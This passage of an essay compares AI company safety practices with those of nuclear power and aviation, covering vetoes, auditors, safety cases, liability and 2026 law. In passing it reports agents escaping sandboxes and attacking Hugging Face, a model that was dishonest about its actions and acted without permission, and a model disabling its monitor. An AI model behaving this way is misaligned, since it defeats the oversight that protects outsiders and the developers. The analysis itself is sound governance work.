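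A company that tightens its rules only after each accident would also count as a learner under the test. NASA redesigned its boosters after Challenger, and Uber set up a safety department after its car killed Elaine Herzberg. Such learning is valuable, but Robinson objects to it because it requires something to go wrong first. GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case in the table where a company acted on a test result before anyone outside the company was at risk. OpenAI's 30-minute rule will be a harder trial, because it will set the company back most when an alert stops an important training run while a rival is ahead.

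## Would the safety practices of nuclear power and aviation work in an AI company?

OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies only after something has set off an alarm. David Robinson wanted AI companies to borrow much more from nuclear plants and airports, and by late 2026 they had tried several of those practices, at least on a small scale. Some would probably have helped against the attack on Hugging Face, while others are meant for accidents that haven't happened yet.

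### Who can stop a release?

The US Navy's submarine programme separates the engineers who approve designs from the managers who answer for cost and schedule. An AI company that copied this would need someone who could refuse to let it train or release a model, whose pay didn't depend on the launch date, and whom the chief executive couldn't quietly overrule.

OpenAI has partly adopted such practices. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news article by 卜, describes the company's September 2026 guidelines for large training runs. Under them, the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. The senior leader in charge of a run is also answerable for its safety in performance reviews.

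Three vetoes protect less than they seem to if all three reviewers rely on the same evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that each reviewer recognises half of dangerous runs. If they judge independently, at least one of them will object in 87.5 per cent of dangerous cases. If they all read one summary by the team that wants to go ahead, the figure could be close to 50 per cent. Vetoes also stop some safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one safe run in twenty, three reviewers judging independently will block about 14 per cent of them.

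GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved in September, is the best evidence that safety tests can stop a release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes press reports that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. A safety veto would matter more for a model that customers wanted and that mainly endangered other people.

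A veto would not have helped on 27 June, because OpenAI's on-call staff lacked the information that would have made them want to stop the test that led to the attack.

### Can staff report problems safely?

Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A similar system for AI would collect reports from engineers at every company, remove identifying details and warn the other companies. In 2026, agents got out of tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic and reached real organisations. If someone at either company had noticed an early escape and reported it, the other could have checked its own sandboxes.

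AI engineers would find it harder than pilots to report safety problems without giving away secrets. A pilot can describe a near collision without revealing anything useful to a rival airline, but an engineer's account of a model's behaviour may reveal how the company built it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers while investigating a leak about its model designs. In Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

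Two of the fired employees, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had exchanged messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack, on an app that OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with the investigators and had authorised Balesni to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but whoever is right about the firings, people who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

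Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. In aviation, pilots know the deadline for filing a report and what conduct reporting won't excuse. An AI company could similarly protect engineers for any report they send only to a named outside body, even if it contains trade secrets.

### How much do outside evaluators see?

Amodei and Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started doing this for a team from METR, which will publish its results. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model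 architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them is checking whether the company follows its own safety rules.

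Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused. An evaluator under these restrictions would struggle to report something like the advice of 27 June, which was a staff decision, not model behaviour.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so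 even a good audit still requires some trust in the company.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

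Audits of AI companies also go out of date quickly. METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time. Less than four months later, Hugging Face was attacked by OpenAI's agents, some of which OpenAI had trained after the assessment ended. INPO can evaluate a nuclear plant every two years because the plant changes little between visits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change.

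The hardest problem may be that companies choose their evaluators and may not invite a critical one back. Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose financial ties and that a separate body accredit auditors and hold them to account. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a shared standards body by early 2027. It could do for AI what INPO does for reactors if it inspects its members and can penalise them, but if it only publishes standards, it will be more like the early years of Responsible Care, when chemical companies could join and change very little.

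### A safety case before each large training run

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

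Under OpenAI's guidelines, the training team must argue that training won't reward bad behaviour, that the sandboxes will contain the model and that monitors will notice if something goes wrong. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team must respond before senior leaders decide. If a new discovery undermines the argument, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model must also pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before release.

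If OpenAI had written a safety case in May 2026, it would have had to claim that agents in separate sandboxes couldn't talk to one another or reach the internet. When staff noticed the agents' message board later that month, they would have known that the claim was false, and the plan to pause would have applied. Without a safety case, the board was an odd discovery that contradicted no claim that anyone had signed. A safety case would have helped only if the people who found the board had also read the safety case.

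thezvi thinks OpenAI should count it as an incident when a model tries to misbehave, even if a safeguard stops it. Otherwise a blocked escape may look like a success, as many near misses do. He also doubts that completing every item on OpenAI's list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about an approach that works by listing risks.

OpenAI admits that it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. Aviation's calculations of how failures could combine are also difficult to apply to AI. Ice can disable two sensors on an aircraft at once by accident, but an AI agent may keep searching until it finds a gap in every layer of protection, and the skill that gets it through one layer will probably help with the next.

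A company can learn more by attacking its own defences. OpenAI says it continually has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes. Those models may be weaker than the one a new training run will produce, so a safety case should cover only a limited stretch of training before the company has to make it again.

### One test result, two procedures

A hypothetical company plans to release a model on Friday. In two of 200 test runs, the model switched off the software monitoring it. One engineer thinks a bug made this look like part of the task, but nobody can be sure by Friday.

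| | Release unless someone shows harm | Release only if the team shows safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove something? | The safety engineer must show that the model is dangerous. | The product team must show that the model switches off its monitor less than once in 1,000 runs. |
| What do the two odd runs mean? | They have a plausible innocent explanation and hurt nobody. | They leave the question open. Even 200 clean runs could not rule out a rate of 1.5 per cent. |
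| What happens on Friday? | The company releases the model and asks someone to look into the bug. | The team repairs the test and starts 3,000 more runs, which take two weeks. |
| What if the fault is real? | Customers or outsiders may discover it. | The team should see it about 30 times, and the company keeps the model back. |
| What if it was only a bug? | The company has lost nothing. | The company releases a safe model two weeks late. |

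Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much damage the fault could do. Suppose the delay costs $40 million and there is a 10 per cent chance that the fault is real. If a real fault would do $2 billion of damage, waiting avoids $200 million of damage on average, so the company should wait. If it would do only $100 million, waiting avoids $10 million on average, and the company should release the model and watch it closely. But if the company would pay only a tenth of the damage, it would expect to save just $20 million by waiting even in the $2 billion case, so it would prefer to release on Friday.

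The stricter procedure can also amount to a ban. To show that the model switches off its monitor less than once in a million runs, the team would need 3 million clean runs, which would take 38 years at the same pace. Even those runs might mislead the team, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. OpenAI asks developers in its guidelines to track whether models do this.

### Making someone pay for the damage

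By law, nuclear operators know in advance how they will pay for an accident, up to a fixed limit. A similar law for AI could require developers to carry insurance and to pay for serious harm even if victims don't prove carelessness.

Insurers may not want the business. They price policies from past claims, and few claims exist for severe AI accidents. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject those requests quickly, and to require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks. An insurer would also need to know how careful a company was, as the nuclear insurer does from INPO evaluations, so this proposal depends on good audits.

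No insurance policy could cover a $10 trillion catastrophe. To get around this, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose a company's models have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing that catastrophe, or $1 billion of damage a year on average. They also have a 1-in-10 chance each year of a related accident that does $5 million of damage. If a court added $10 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the company would pay an extra $1 billion a year on average, equal to the average yearly damage from the catastrophe it could never pay for.

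A $10 billion penalty would be affordable for a company worth a trillion dollars but not for one worth $2 billion. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about that probability. Larger penalties for small accidents would also give companies more reason to hide them. Still, the proposal suits accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where the same behaviour in a stronger model might do more damage than OpenAI could pay for.

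### Is AI too new for borrowed rules?

Reactor engineers have a settled theory of how heat moves through a core, and airlines have data from tens of millions of flights a year, but AI developers have no comparable theory or data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the field has little stable scientific consensus and that its practices often fit badly with established ways of managing risk.

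Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, think people exaggerate the novelty. They point to hazards that have preceded disasters in many industries and are common in technology companies, such as constant rushing and a culture where nobody wants to hear bad news.

The technology's novelty matters more for some practices than others. Without good theory or failure statistics, a company can't calculate that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Even without these, it can require staff to stop a test when they can't explain an intrusion, and it can make sure that the people leading a response know what another team saw in May. Most of OpenAI's worst mistakes before the attack on Hugging Face were failures to take ordinary precautions like these.

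The speed of AI development is a stronger objection. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing defended a new system on the 737 MAX by pointing to its successful use in a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. An AI company that releases a new model every few weeks will be tempted to reuse most of its last safety case. OpenAI planned GPT-6.1 Astra as the successor to a model it had started releasing only weeks before. The new model did worse on alignment tests, so evidence about the old one would have been falsely reassuring.

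Rapid change also makes caution harder to maintain. A pilot runs through the same checks before every flight and will be on board if the checks miss a fault. AI researchers constantly get new tasks and rarely see a severe accident, and they might not know the people it hurt. But some of their work repeats, such as answering alerts, handing over between shifts and restarting a paused run. They can practise these tasks in drills, and OpenAI's attacks on its own sandboxes could serve as realistic ones. However, staff who see breakouts every week may start to treat them as normal.

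Borrowed practices can also become empty routines, as may have happened with Ontario's surgical checklists. Kroll and colleagues warn against companies producing audits and documents without evidence that these reduce risk, and recommend rewarding people who are relentlessly critical. OpenAI's written dissents are a step in that direction, but an employee who writes one because the form requires it may not look very hard for problems.

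Critics of nuclear regulation argue that it led to deaths by making reactors so expensive that people burned coal instead. AI rules could do similar harm if they delayed a useful medical tool, for example. But some precautions are fairly cheap. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors. If that computing hypothetically cost $1 billion, the monitoring would add $200 million. Society would benefit overall if the monitoring reduced the probability of a $100 billion accident by more than 0.2 percentage points.

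Nobody can measure a change that small, so a regulator would have to rely on judgment. The critics' point is most convincing against rules that demand proof nobody can obtain, like the 3 million test runs. It is a reason to reserve the strictest requirements for the most capable models, as OpenAI does with its monitoring.

### What the law now requires

The main laws and agreements require companies to disclose more and admit more inspectors, but few change who pays for an accident or who can prevent one.

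| Measure | What it requires | Does it change who bears the loss? | Does it change who can stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law protects some whistleblowers. | No. Fines reach at most $1 million per violation. | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar disclosure, with incident reports due within 72 hours. | No | No |
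| Illinois SB 315 | Outside audits of frontier developers. | No, though audits could give courts and insurers evidence. | Not through an audit alone |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks. | Only through fines, which don't go to victims. | Yes. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. | No | No. It is voluntary. |

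A separate EU law changes who bears some losses. For products sold after 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation for harm from defective software, including AI, without proving that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

An American court could also stop a company's work. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order halting ChatGPT's development until outsiders had approved its safeguards. thezvi was unsure whether the case had merit. OpenAI said it was open to working with states on industry-wide rules.

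The Commission has the strongest power in the table, but it mainly applies to what companies sell in Europe. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how it would comply with the Californian and European rules. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get round human oversight. A power to withdraw models from the market would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model behind it was an unreleased prototype.
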